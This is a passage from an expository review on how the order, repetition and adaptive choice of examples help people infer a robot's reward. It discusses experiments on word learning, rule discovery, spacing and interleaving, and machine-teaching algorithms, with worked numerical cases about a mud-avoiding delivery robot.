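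In the main experiment, 64 students watched five videos for each invented word, mixed with videos for other words. For most students, only one of the five was informative, and it came first, third or fifth. In another version, 35 students had a break of one to three days just before the informative video.

| Position of the informative video | Right on that video | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
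| First | 66% | 37% |
| Third | 39% | 9% |
| Fifth | 22% | 10% |
| Third, after a break | 45% | 17% |
| Fifth, after a break | 47% | 18% |

At the end, students who had seen the informative video first were about four times as likely to know the word as those who had seen the same videos in other orders. A learner with full memory would have done equally well in every order.

Forgetting earlier scenes doesn't fully explain the result either. If people remembered only their current guess and, when it failed, picked a new one from the current scene, they should do about as well with the informative video in fifth place as in first. Only people whose old guess happened to fit the new scene would be held back. Yet accuracy on that video fell from 66 percent in first place to 22 percent in fifth. Medina and colleagues suggest that a failed guess leaves some confusion that fades with time. The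 break significantly raised accuracy on the fifth video, from 22 to 47 percent, but the other improvements after a break were not statistically significant. A break would also help students who were tired or had given up on a word.

Students who saw the informative video first fell from 66 percent correct to 37 percent by the end, because many dropped the right answer along the way. Students were more likely to repeat a guess when the next video supported it (45 percent of the time) than when it didn't (19 percent). A video counted as supporting a guess if at least one person who had seen only that video had suggested the same word. This favors following a clear first example with others in which the right guess still looks plausible.

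### Building a complicated reward from simpler parts

Order matters for a different reason if people revise their guesses by small changes. Even if they can see every example at once, they may be unable to get from their first guess to the true reward.

Suppose the delivery robot avoids both mud and crowds. Viewers consider four possibilities: it avoids neither, only mud, only crowds, or both. The teacher has two examples. In the *simple example*, the robot goes around mud when nobody is nearby. In the *combined example*, the direct route goes through mud and a crowd, two slightly longer routes each avoid one of them, and the longest route avoids both. The robot takes the longest route, which only a robot that avoids both would take.

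Suppose 75 of the 300 viewers start with each guess. They remember every example, but after each one they can add or remove only one thing in their guess about what the robot avoids, and they do so only if the new guess fits every example so far.

If the combined example comes first, the viewers who guessed only mud or only crowds each make one change and reach the true reward. The 75 who guessed neither keep their guess, because no single change makes it fit. The simple example doesn't help them afterward, since adding mud still leaves the combined example unexplained. If the simple example comes first, those 75 add mud, and the combined example then leads them to add crowds. All 300 viewers finish with the true reward, compared with 225 in the other order.

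The trap depends on viewers treating a near miss as a complete failure. Suppose they use the forgiving likelihood instead, with weights of −3 on both mud and crowds, and that the two middle routes take one extra step and the longest route takes two. The robot's choice of the longest route then has a probability of 0.07 under the guess that it avoids neither, 0.24 under a guess that it avoids one, and 0.78 under the guess that it avoids both. Adding mud or crowds to the guess raises the probability each time, so the combined example alone can lead people to the true reward if they make enough small changes.

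Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue that people can develop a broad picture of the world only incrementally, by changing or recombining parts of the picture they already have. The best evidence that this makes order important is in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2024). Participants watched an animated egg bump into a stick and change the stick's number of segments. The new number was the old one multiplied by the number of stripes on the egg, minus the number of spots.

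One group first saw three eggs with stripes but no spots, then three with both. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. After each set, participants wrote down the rule and predicted what eight new eggs would do. The table combines the first experiment with a replication that swapped the roles of stripes and spots.

| | Simple set first (107 people) | Complicated set first (117 people) |
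|---|---|---|
| Wrote a complicated or case-by-case rule after the first set | 32% | 89% |
| Wrote the true rule at the end | 38% | 6% |
| Predictions that matched the true rule at the end | 45% | 23% |

Of the people who worked out the multiplication from the simple set, 79 percent went on to find the whole rule. Of the people who saw the complicated set first and wrote a complicated rule, half kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simple examples. The test eggs differed from those in the examples, and other rules could also fit the examples, so the predictions measure agreement with the researchers' rule.

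All six examples stayed on the screen, so forgetting can't easily explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues propose that people store a useful part of a rule and treat it as a single building block. A model that did this reproduced the effect of order, while a similar model that couldn't store parts did not. Unlike ordinary local search, reusing a stored part lets people take a large step at once, but it also supports teaching the parts first. An earlier study, *Powering up causal generalization* (2022), also found that people discovered a compound rule only when the examples came in a helpful order.

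Two further experiments, with 240 people in total, tested whether the order could also determine how people combine the parts. The later examples allowed either multiplying first or subtracting first. When the multiplication examples came first, 25 percent of people wrote the rule that multiplies first, compared with 9 percent when the subtraction examples came first. Seeing the subtraction examples first made that rule harder to find, but very few people in that group wrote the rule that subtracts first instead. People may have preferred to multiply first whatever they saw, and they were able to scroll back and study the examples in any order.

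### Most informative first or simplest first?

The explanations for order effects lead to conflicting advice. A teacher who worries that viewers consider only a few guesses and may drop the true reward should start with the example that rules out the most alternatives, which is the combined example for the robot that avoids mud and crowds. A teacher who thinks viewers revise their guesses in small steps should start with the simple example.

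The table shows how many of the 300 viewers would hold the true reward under the strict likelihood. The four guesses are equally common at the start, and the viewers with two guesses never come up with new ones.

| How viewers revise their guesses | Combined example only | Combined, then simple | Simple, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, redrawn using all examples | 300 | 300 | 300 |
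| One guess, changed one part at a time | 225 | 225 | 300 |
| Two guesses, redrawn from each other | 131 | 131 | 122 |

If there is time for both examples, the teacher should start with the simple one. Starting with the combined example would help about nine of the two-guess viewers but hurt 75 of those who change one part at a time. If there is time for only one example, the teacher should show the combined one, because viewers can't learn from the simple example alone whether the robot also avoids crowds. These numbers come from an invented case, and different starting guesses could bring them closer together.

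The experiments on words and eggs need not conflict either, even though the informative video worked best at the beginning and the complicated eggs worked badly there. Medina and colleagues called a video informative if most people understood it without help. The complicated eggs don't meet that standard because, although they narrowed down the possible rules a great deal, 89 percent of the people who saw them first wrote a complicated or case-by-case rule.

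A robot's teacher could apply the same standard by showing each candidate example, on its own, to a few people who know nothing about the robot. A good opening example would lead most of them to guess the true reward or a correct part of it, such as "it avoids mud".

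## When does showing an example again help?

A teacher who has only two or three useful examples can show each of them more than once. A viewer with perfect memory who trusts the robot to take its best route gains nothing from the repeats. A viewer who thinks the robot sometimes makes mistakes becomes more confident, often without good reason. A forgetful viewer can gain a lot, but usually only if other examples come between the repeats.

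### What a second viewing adds

Under the strict likelihood, an exact repeat leaves the posterior unchanged, because the first viewing already ruled out every reward the repeat could rule out. A one-guess learner with full memory also gains nothing, because their guess already fits the example and any new guess they draw later will take it into account.

With the forgiving likelihood, however, a replay can make viewers more confident in a wrong reward. Suppose the teacher replays a recording of the short detour, and viewers count the replay as a second choice by the robot, even though it made only one trip. The second viewing raises the probability they give Mud-averse, the wrong reward, from 0.59 to 0.72 and lowers the probability they give Balanced from 0.29 to 0.26.

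A replay provides new evidence if the viewer might have misjudged what the robot did the first time. Suppose viewers know that the robot always takes its best route, but one time in five they misjudge which way it went, independently at each viewing. After one viewing in which the robot seems to go around, a viewer gives Balanced a probability of 0.32. After two such viewings, the probability is 0.38, and with more it approaches 0.40, the value for a viewer who saw the trip perfectly. Replays can establish what the robot did, but not why. They can't establish what it did if every viewing misleads in the same way, for example because the camera angle hides the mud.

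The table shows the probability of Balanced after repeated viewings of the short detour.

| Viewings | Sees perfectly, trusts the robot | Sometimes misjudges the route | Counts each replay as a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

A second real trip gives viewers evidence that a replay doesn't. If the robot might take a wrong turn, seeing it choose the same route on another day is evidence that the first choice was no accident. But going around still fits Mud-averse better than Balanced, so more short detours would keep pushing viewers toward the wrong reward. Repeating the whole set is safer than repeating one example because the long detour corrects this. If viewers who count every viewing see both examples twice, the probability they give Balanced rises from 0.64 to 0.89.

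### Why alternating helps people who forget

When viewers use the strict likelihood and remember only the latest example, their guess always fits the example that produced it. Repeating an example can therefore change their guess only if the guess has changed since they last saw that example.

As before, after seeing the short detour and then the long one, about 171 of the 300 viewers (a share of 0.571) guess Balanced and the other 129 guess Shortest.

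| Order of examples | Holding Balanced after each example | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| Short, long | 120, 171 | 0.571 |
| Short, short, long, long | 120, 120, 171, 171 | 0.571 |
| Short, long, short, long | 120, 171, 223, 245 | 0.816 |

Showing an example twice in a row has no added effect, because after the first showing nobody holds a guess that it contradicts. When the teacher alternates between the two examples, some viewers return to Shortest after seeing the long detour. The next short detour contradicts their guess and gives them another chance to find Balanced. Neither example contradicts Balanced, so viewers who reach it stay there.

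A viewer who redraws misses Balanced 60 percent of the time after the short detour and 71.4 percent of the time after the long one. Each pair after the first therefore multiplies the share of viewers who are wrong by 0.6 × 0.714, or about 0.43. It takes four pairs to get 95 percent of viewers to the true reward and six to get 99 percent. If there is time for only three examples, showing the short detour first and last works better, leaving 223 viewers on Balanced compared with about 208 when the long detour is first and last.

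Alternating is less effective if these forgetful viewers treat the robot's choices as noisy. Under the version of win-stay, lose-sample that Bonawitz's team compared with people, viewers sometimes abandon Balanced too. About 110 of the 300 hold Balanced after one pair and 136 after two alternating pairs, then the number levels off near 150. Showing each example twice in a row leaves 89 on Balanced, fewer than showing each once, because the second long detour draws viewers toward Shortest.

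If viewers remember more than one example, a repeat can help even if it contradicts nobody's guess. Suppose viewers use the strict likelihood and remember the last two examples. The teacher shows the short detour, a trip over dry ground and then the long detour. By the time the long detour contradicts the Mud-averse viewers' guess, they have forgotten the short one, and only 171 of the 300 viewers finish on Balanced. If the teacher repeats the short detour just before the long one, the repeat changes nobody's guess, but all 300 finish on Balanced. Repeating it before the dry trip would not help.

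### Cycling through many examples

The mud robot is an easy case for alternating examples because there are only two wrong rewards, so anyone who is wrong after one example holds the guess that the other rules out. When there are more wrong rewards, viewers may wait a long time for the example that contradicts their guess.

Balbach and Zeugmann (2011), in *Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback*, calculate how long this takes for artificial learners. Their learner is the forgetful learner described earlier, except that when it needs a new guess, it is equally likely to pick any guess that fits the examples it remembers. They measure success by the average number of examples the learner sees before reaching the true guess.

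One of their cases can describe a robot that avoids ten kinds of ground. The learner considers the true reward and ten wrong ones, each leaving out a different kind of ground. An example of the robot avoiding gravel contradicts only the guess that leaves out gravel. If the learner remembers just that example, it has a one in ten chance of picking the true reward next.

A teacher who can't see the learner's guess can show the ten examples in a fixed order and then start again. The first example produces the first draw, and on average the learner needs nine more. Each of these takes five examples on average, because the learner has to wait for the one that contradicts its current guess. The total is 1 + 9 × 5 = 46 examples, compared with 10 if the teacher could see every guess. For a general number n of kinds of ground, the average is

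1 + n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

Doubling n thus makes teaching take about four times as long.

Balbach and Zeugmann also point out that repeating an example can't change a guess while the learner still remembers it. This is why the fixed order spaces repeats of each example as far apart as possible. They say this order is the best possible for a learner who remembers one example, and suspect it is also the best for longer memories.

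With a memory of five examples, the average falls from 46 to about 20, and with a memory of ten it falls to about 8. (The paper's simplified formula for longer memories contains an algebra mistake, which would make a learner who remembers two examples slower than one who remembers one. These figures come from the expression before it was simplified.)

Memory matters even more if the learner has to decide separately whether the robot avoids each kind of ground. Ten kinds of ground allow 1,024 possible guesses. According to the analysis in *Recent Developments in Algorithmic Teaching*, an earlier survey by the same researchers, a learner who remembers only the latest example needs 512 examples on average, even if every one contradicts their current guess. Each additional example they can remember roughly halves that number. A learner who remembers everything needs at most ten examples.

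No matter how many examples the teacher shows, success is certain only if the learner can remember enough of them to single out the true guess. That takes two examples for the mud robot, so the viewers who remember only one get closer to full success as they see more, but never reach it.

A simple cycle can be hard to plan well. In another case from the 2011 paper, the learner has to discover that only two of four features matter. The teacher uses the same four examples in three different endless loops, two of which differ only in their starting point. The average number of examples needed ranges from 28.0 to 34.2, depending on the loop. *Teaching Memoryless Randomized Learners Without Feedback* (2006) proves that finding the shortest possible average time for a learner with no memory of earlier examples is NP-hard, and studies cycling as a practical substitute.

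These results are proofs about artificial learners that never misread an example and consider every guess equally plausible. The long block experiment suggested that people remember more than the last one or two tests, so the theory is a better guide to how far apart to space repeats than to how many to show.

### Deciding what to review

People don't forget an example after a fixed number of others, as those learners do. Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, use a model in which memories fade gradually. The teacher has a set of flashcards, each showing a picture whose name the learner must recall. After each attempt, the teacher reveals the answer. The chance of recalling a card later is

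2^(−time since the card was last shown ÷ half-life).

The half-life is the time it takes for this chance to fall to one-half. In the setting for difficult cards, one successful recall gives a half-life of eight steps, where a step is one flashcard, and a second raises it to 64. If the learner fails the first attempt and then sees the answer, the half-life is only about three steps. A card the learner has just failed therefore needs to be shown again much sooner than one they have recalled twice.

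The teacher wants the highest average chance of recall across all the cards and the whole session. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, so Hunziker's team uses a greedy rule that shows whichever card is expected to raise this average most. The rule achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible average if showing a card later never adds more than showing it now and the learner's answers don't affect the benefit. Otherwise, the guarantee depends on how the learner's memory works, and the researchers prove nearly perfect results only for learners with strong memories.

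They tested the greedy rule on 80 people learning German words and 320 learning to recognize animal species. Each person studied 15 cards over 40 steps. The table shows how much the average score rose between a quiz before teaching and one afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-values compare each alternative with the greedy rule.

| Schedule | German words | Animal species |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.57 | 0.48 |
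| Card with the lowest predicted recall | 0.49 (p = 0.07) | 0.41 (p = 0.002) |
| Fixed rotation | 0.46 (p = 0.02) | 0.39 (p < 0.0001) |
| Random | 0.47 (p = 0.02) | 0.25 (p < 0.0001) |

The greedy rule did best in both tasks, but the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The analysis treats each person's 15 answers as independent, so 20 people studying German under one schedule count as 300 observations. Hunziker and colleagues also chose the memory settings in advance instead of fitting them to each learner, and the sessions lasted only 25 minutes. They never showed the same card twice in a row, because people could have copied the answer from the previous screen.

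Recalling an animal's name is also much simpler than inferring a reward. Someone can remember perfectly that the robot went around the mud and still hold the guess Mud-averse. The memory becomes useful when a later example contradicts that guess and the person has to find a reward that fits both examples. Flashcard schedules can help a teacher keep examples in the person's memory until then, but they don't determine which examples the person needs.

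### Alternating or grouping different examples

Psychologists have also compared alternating with grouping when every example is new. The evidence generally favors alternating, although the effect depends on the material. *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, found that people who saw examples from different categories in alternation scored an average of 0.42 standard deviations higher on later tests than people who saw one category at a time.

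In an influential experiment by Kornell and Bjork (2008), participants studied six landscapes by each of 12 artists. All six paintings came in a row for half of the artists, while paintings by the other artists alternated. Participants then had to say who had painted new landscapes, and they did better with the artists whose paintings had alternated.

| Material | Advantage of alternating, in standard deviations |
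|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Words | −0.39 |

The negative figure for words means grouping worked better. One such study taught people the rules for pronouncing French words. For explanatory texts and tastes, the overall difference was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that people compare each example with the one before it. They notice differences between artists when consecutive paintings are by different artists, and similarities when the paintings are by the same artist. If so, alternating should help most when categories are easy to confuse, and grouping should help when people need to find what varied examples have in common.

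The meta-analysis supports the first prediction, since alternating helped more when the categories resembled each other. But alternating also helped more when the examples within a category differed from each other, a case where one might expect grouping to work well. Brunmair and Richter consider their results consistent with the explanation as a whole.

Alternating helps the forgetful viewers of the mud robot for a different reason. Forgetting lets them return to a guess that an earlier example can contradict again. With paintings, Kang and Pashler found that adding time between alternating examples made learning worse, which should not happen if forgetting explained the benefit. Their result suggests that people need to compare neighboring examples while both are fresh.

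Both accounts support alternating the short and long detours. Seeing them one after the other makes a viewer more likely to notice that the routes differ in length and that this affects the robot's choice. Grouping might be better if the robot avoids puddles, wet leaves and mud because its wheels slip on all of them. Seeing those trips together could help a viewer notice that the robot avoids wet ground. No study in the meta-analysis taught people a robot's reward, so applying its findings here is an analogy.

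The experiments on alternating also provide little evidence about exact repeats, because the participants saw different examples of each category. Research on spacing is more relevant. Brunmair and Richter note that many studies have found that people remember repeated items better when time passes between the repeats. That supports spacing out replays of a robot's trip, at least if the aim is for people to remember the trip.

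### Keeping earlier examples in view

A teacher can avoid much of this repetition by leaving earlier examples on the screen. If a picture of the short detour stays visible while the long detour plays, even viewers who remember only the latest example can check a new guess against both. All 180 viewers who held Mud-averse would then move to Balanced, and the whole group of 300 would be right after two examples. Alternating the same examples twice brings only 245 of them to the right guess.

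This assumes that viewers look at the earlier picture and use it. In the noisy block experiments in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, every participant had a record of every test in view, so the results don't show how much the record helped, or whether people needed it to remember the earlier tests.

A visible record can also help people compare similar examples. In the line-sorting experiment, participants could tell similar lines apart when they saw them side by side. For the mud robot, the teacher could put the two-step and four-step detours next to each other.

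Each picture would have to show both the route the robot took and the one it rejected, so that viewers can see whether a dry route existed. The teacher should also mark how many extra steps the detour would take, so that viewers don't have to recount them for each new guess. With many examples, people may stop checking the older ones, so the teacher could keep only the few that together rule out the wrong rewards. For the mud robot, those are one example with a short detour and one with a long detour.

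## How can a teacher find and correct a wrong early guess?

A teacher who fixes every example in advance has to prepare for all the wrong guesses that viewers might hold. If the teacher can ask questions along the way, they only have to correct the guess that a particular viewer has. For the mud robot, this takes four steps:

1. Describe a situation and ask the viewer which way the robot will go.
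2. Work out from the answer which reward the viewer probably has in mind.
3. Show the robot in a situation where that reward predicts the wrong behavior.
4. Ask about another situation, and continue until the viewer's answers fit the true reward.

Some programs that teach people about robots already test their users and then show examples that correct their mistakes. This suits people who hold one guess at a time about the reward, because they base all their answers on that guess, so a few answers can reveal it.

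### From an answer to a guess

Suppose a viewer's first guess comes from the prior, so it is Shortest with probability 0.5, Balanced with probability 0.2 and Mud-averse with probability 0.3. Before showing any examples, the teacher asks which way the robot will go when the dry route is two steps longer, and then when it is four steps longer. Nine times in ten, the viewer gives the answer that follows from their guess. Otherwise they make a mistake, perhaps by miscounting the steps, and give the other answer.

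This viewer says the robot will go around the mud both times. Someone who holds Mud-averse gives those answers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Someone who holds Balanced gives them only by slipping on the four-step question (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), and someone who holds Shortest has to slip twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Multiplying by the priors gives 0.243 for Mud-averse, 0.018 for Balanced and 0.005 for Shortest, which add up to 0.266. The probability that the viewer holds Mud-averse is therefore 0.243 ÷ 0.266, or about 0.91.

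| Answer for two steps | Answer for four steps | Shortest | Balanced | Mud-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosses | crosses | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| goes around | crosses | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| goes around | goes around | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| crosses | goes around | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

A viewer who answers both questions correctly has only a 0.69 probability of holding the Balanced guess, because few people start with it and someone with a more common guess would give the same answers after a single mistake. If the viewer also correctly answers two more questions of the same kind, the probability rises to 0.95. No guess predicts the answers in the last row, so the teacher should ask again before choosing an example.

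### Which question to ask

A viewer can do well on a test while holding the wrong reward. If the teacher asks about ten different patches of mud, each with a dry route two steps longer, someone who holds Mud-averse can get all ten right. The teacher learns that this person doesn't hold Shortest, but can't tell whether they hold Mud-averse or Balanced.

Viewers who hold different likely guesses would answer a good question differently. Before any examples, the two-step question divides viewers evenly, with half predicting that the robot will cross. The four-step question divides them 70 to 30, so it is slightly less informative. Once viewers have seen and remembered the short detour, only the Balanced and Mud-averse guesses remain. Another two-step question would then be useless, but the four-step question would separate the two guesses, apart from slips.

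The teacher could also identify a viewer's guess with one question instead of two, by asking the viewer to draw the robot's route past two muddy patches, where avoiding the first takes two extra steps and avoiding the second takes four. A viewer who holds Shortest would draw a route through both patches, one who holds Mud-averse would go around both, and one who holds Balanced would go around only the first.

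If viewers might think that mud is worth any whole number of steps from zero to nine, the teacher can ask about a detour near the middle of that range, then repeat with the range that remains after each answer. This finds a viewer's guess in at most four questions if the viewer makes no slips. If the teacher instead asks how many steps mud is worth, the answer might be an average that doesn't match the guess the viewer uses to predict the robot. Vul and colleagues suspect that people combine several possibilities when making graded judgments.

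### Why the example has to contradict the guess

Suppose a viewer's answers suggest that their guess is Mud-averse. The long detour contradicts that guess. Another short detour would fit it, so a viewer who keeps a guess until it fails would have no reason to look for a better one.

A wrong diagnosis does little harm, because under the strict likelihood none of the robot's trips can contradict Balanced. If the viewer already held Balanced and answered the four-step question wrong by mistake, they lose only the time spent watching the long detour.

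The teacher can combine the question and the counterexample by asking for a prediction and then showing what the robot does. If a Mud-averse viewer predicts that the robot will take a four-step detour, the recording of it crossing the mud contradicts the viewer's guess. The teacher still needs to test again, because the viewer may have forgotten the short detour and switched to Shortest, or dismissed the crossing as a mistake.

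### How much does seeing the guess help?

For viewers who remember only the latest example, we can calculate how many examples it takes on average before they first hold Balanced. Let S be this number for someone on Shortest and M the number for someone on Mud-averse. A teacher who sees the guess always shows the example that contradicts it. After the short detour, a viewer on Shortest has a 0.6 chance of moving to Mud-averse. After the long detour, a viewer on Mud-averse has a 0.714 chance of moving to Shortest. So

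S = 1 + 0.6 × M

M = 1 + 0.714 × S.

The solution is S = 2.8 and M = 3. Half the viewers start on Shortest, 30 percent start on Mud-averse, and the rest need no examples. The average is therefore 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 examples.

A teacher who can't see the guess but alternates the examples, starting with the short detour, needs 2.6 examples on average. The first example changes nothing for the 30 percent of people who start on Mud-averse, but each later example contradicts the guess of everyone who is still wrong. If the teacher picks each example at random, half the examples contradict nothing and the average is 4.6.

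| How the teacher chooses | Viewers always give up a contradicted guess | Viewers keep it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Sees each viewer's guess | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Alternates, short detour first | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Picks at random | 4.6 | 5.8 |

Seeing the person's guess helps a teacher more when people sometimes ignore a counterexample. Someone who ignores the short detour still guesses Shortest when the long detour appears, so an alternating teacher wastes that example too. A teacher who sees the guess can immediately show the short detour again, or a clearer version of it.

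A teacher who sees viewers' guesses also knows when to stop. If viewers always give up a contradicted guess, a teacher who can't see the guesses has to show everyone seven alternating examples to get at least 95 percent of these viewers to Balanced, even though 20 percent were right from the start. A teacher who sees the guesses and shows up to seven examples gets 96 percent of viewers to Balanced with an average of 2.2 examples.

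Questions take time too. Suppose one question reveals the learner's guess and takes as long as an example. If the teacher asks before the first example and after every later one, the average is about 5.4 examples and questions combined. That is still fewer than seven, but needing two questions each time would bring the average to seven or more.

When the earlier examples stay in view and viewers use them, two examples of the mud robot's behavior are enough for everyone. Asking for viewers' guesses first would save an average of 0.7 examples but require at least one question, so it is hardly worthwhile. The teacher should show both examples and then test the viewers. Seeing the guesses can save many more examples when more mistakes are possible, as in Balbach and Zeugmann's case with ten wrong guesses.

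### Letting a program decide when to ask

*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that weighs the time a question takes against its benefit. The program treats teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which each action can change a situation that the decision maker can't see directly. Here the hidden situation is what the learner believes. The program keeps a probability for each possible belief and updates these probabilities after every answer. It then plans two or three actions ahead and chooses the next action that should lead to mastery in the least time.

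The program can show an example or ask a question, and after a question it can either reveal the answer or withhold it. It plans with one of three models of the learner. In the first, the learner holds one guess and redraws it using only the latest example. In the second, the learner also holds one guess but checks new guesses against the latest example and two earlier ones. In the third, the learner keeps a full posterior, meaning a probability for every possible guess. In all three, the learner sometimes ignores an example or answers at random.

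In the first task, people worked out which number from 0 to 5 each of six letters stood for, using sums such as A + B = 3. There are 720 possible answers. In the second, they learned a rule for picking numbers between 1 and 100, such as "multiples of 7" or "from 64 to 83", from more than 6,000 possible rules. Rafferty and colleagues report, from simulations and experiments with people, that planning can speed up learning in both tasks compared with baseline teaching.

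Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, repeated the simulations but not the human experiments. They compared the planners with random choices and with a simpler program that always shows the example expected to reduce a full-posterior learner's uncertainty the most. They ran each pair of teacher and learner 50 times. The results for the letter task are below, in seconds. The times include the full length of sessions that ended without success.

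| Teacher | Median time, learner using latest example | Share of those learners who failed | Median time, learner using three examples | Median time, full-posterior learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 937 | 50% | 111 | 69 |
| Random, without revealed answers | 814 | 68% | 102 | 81 |
| Most informative example | 462 | 32% | 42 | 42 |
| Planner assuming memory of latest example | 313 | 22% | 63 | 42 |
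| Planner assuming memory of three examples | 466 | 18% | 42 | 42 |
| Planner assuming a full-posterior learner | 795 | 96% | 42 | 42 |

In this table, assuming the learner remembers less than it does adds at most about 20 seconds. When the planner assumes a full-posterior learner but the real learner remembers only the latest example, 96 percent of sessions fail. After about a dozen actions, that planner only asked questions without revealing the answers, because such questions took the least time and it had overestimated what the learner knew. These questions never show the learner that a guess is wrong. The learner kept failing regular assessments, but the planner didn't use the results to revise its estimate of what the learner believed. A teacher of robot behavior should use every answer to revise that estimate, including answers on a final test.

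Brückner and Nioche consider the forgetful learner in the first column implausible as a model of people, because it failed so often while the people in the original study seem to have mostly succeeded. They also suggest improving both one-guess models by making a new guess more likely to resemble the old one.

The replication gives less support to elaborate planning. For learners with some memory, showing the most informative example worked about as well as planning, and no planner was consistently better in the number task. Several results also differed from the original. In the letter task, the planner that assumed memory of only the latest example took about 810 seconds to teach a matching learner in the original simulations and a little over 310 in the replication. For the range from 64 to 83, the most-informative-example program took about 230 seconds in the original but only 12 in the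 replication to teach the learner with more memory.

The replication also suggests that a teacher should not ask too often. A question is worth the time only if the answer could change what the teacher does next. In the letter task, an example took 7 seconds, a plain question 6.6 seconds, and a question with the answer revealed 12 seconds. No planner chose to reveal an answer, and the two that assumed one-guess learners mainly showed examples, asking their first questions only after eight or nine of them.

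People who teach tend to ask more than this. In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis had 50 people guide a simulated student to build a tower from three colored blocks they couldn't see. Participants lost a point for each question or legal instruction. They favored questions even when an instruction would have been the better choice, and in a further experiment, participants asked more when there was more uncertainty. Human teachers may therefore check a viewer's understanding of a robot more often than necessary. But a question couldn't confuse the simulated student or change its mind, so the experiment left out some of the drawbacks of asking a person.

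The rates Rafferty's team estimated from people's answers also help to check those assumed for the mud robot. Depending on the task and learner model, people kept a contradicted guess 14 to 34 percent of the time, so the assumed rate of one in five is realistic. In the number task, they answered at random 10 to 15 percent of the time. Half of the random answers to a yes-or-no question would match the person's guess anyway, so the slip rate was 5 to 7.5 percent, somewhat below the one in ten assumed here.

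### When can a fixed sequence do just as well?

Chen, Singla and colleagues study what a teacher gains by seeing the learner's guess after every example in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018). Their learner remembers all the examples and always picks a guess that fits them. They count how many examples the teacher needs in the worst case, where the learner makes the least helpful choice allowed.

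They prove that seeing the guess doesn't reduce this number if the learner's preference among the remaining guesses doesn't depend on the current one. An unlucky viewer of the mud robot could hold a wrong reward until both detours had appeared, so the worst case is two examples for any teacher. Seeing the guess doesn't improve the worst case for win-stay, lose-sample with full memory either, although that learner prefers its current guess while it fits. Whatever the teacher does, an unlucky viewer can keep choosing wrong rewards until the examples have ruled them all out. On average, seeing the guess reduces the number of examples slightly, from 1.4 to 1.3.

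Adaptive teaching can help in the worst case only if the learner's next guess depends on its current one and there are ties between possible next guesses, so that the teacher can't predict which one the learner will choose. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the learner must find one or two hidden rectangles on a grid. The teacher reveals cells one at a time as inside or outside a rectangle. The learner prefers next guesses that keep the same number of rectangles and move as few edges as possible.

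We can think of the rectangles as areas that a robot refuses to enter. Suppose a viewer believes there are two such areas, but the second, a row of 15 paving stones, isn't forbidden. The teacher shows the robot driving over the middle stone, and the viewer shortens the imagined area to the seven stones on one side. If the teacher can see which side remains, they can show the robot crossing the middle stone of those seven, then the middle of the remaining three, and finally the last stone, so four examples remove the whole area. Without seeing the guess, the teacher may have to show the robot crossing all 15 stones, because any stone it hasn't crossed could be the one the viewer still believes is forbidden.

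Chen and colleagues prove that the best fixed sequence needs more examples than the best adaptive one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as N ÷ log N, where N is the number of cells in the learner's first guess.

To test whether people revise their guesses this way, the researchers asked 215 people to draw rectangles that fitted some revealed cells and then to redraw them after the cells changed. When one rectangle would also have fitted, people who had drawn two kept two 82 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the condition. In one condition, though, people who had drawn one switched to two about half the time, so the preference for keeping the same number was uneven. People also tended to make small changes to a rectangle, but the researchers acknowledge that their drawing tool may have encouraged this by letting people drag the rectangle's edges.

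They then tested teaching on 200 people, who adjusted their rectangles after each new cell. The adaptive program needed significantly fewer examples than random teaching or a program that picked whichever cell ruled out the most possibilities. Its advantage over that program was largest when people had to go from two rectangles to one, and there was almost none when the target had two rectangles.

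This experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from seeing people's guesses, because the adaptive program also assumed that people prefer small changes and the other two didn't. The researchers had a fixed sequence designed for learners with that preference, but they left it out of the human test because it might not have been enough for people who deviated from the model.

### Diagnosing misconceptions

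In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) apply the full loop to people who start with a known mistake. Participants had ten minutes to work out what a "mystery machine" did with numbers. The machine multiplied some numbers by a constant, then added a second constant, and gave no result for the rest. A hint at the start misled half the participants about which numbers the machine accepted and the other half about the constant it added.

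In each round, the teacher showed a number, the participant predicted the result, and the teacher revealed the answer. The researchers' program, AToM, found the starting misconception that best explained the participant's predictions so far. It then modeled a learner who started with that misconception and tracked the probability of every possible rule. It chose the next number to maximize the probability this learner would give the correct rule.

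A counterexample can be hard to find by chance. If the machine accepts or rejects numbers by whether they are greater than 2, but a student thinks the cutoff is 4, only the whole numbers 3 and 4 reveal the mistake. Similarly, only detours longer than three steps expose a Mud-averse viewer's mistake.

In simulations, AToM did almost as well as a program that was given the student's misconception at the start. In the human experiment, AToM and GPT-4, a 2023 language model also tested as a teacher, both did significantly better than choosing numbers at random. Both reached between 0.27 and 0.28 on a score that rewarded participants for getting parts of the rule right early, compared with about 0.21 for random teaching.

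The benefit came entirely from participants who were wrong about which numbers the machine accepted. Those who had the wrong constant did not learn significantly faster than with random numbers. One likely reason is that a wrong constant gives a wrong result for every accepted number, so random numbers provide plenty of counterexamples. A robot's teacher should therefore spend the most effort on diagnosis when few situations would expose viewers' likely mistakes.

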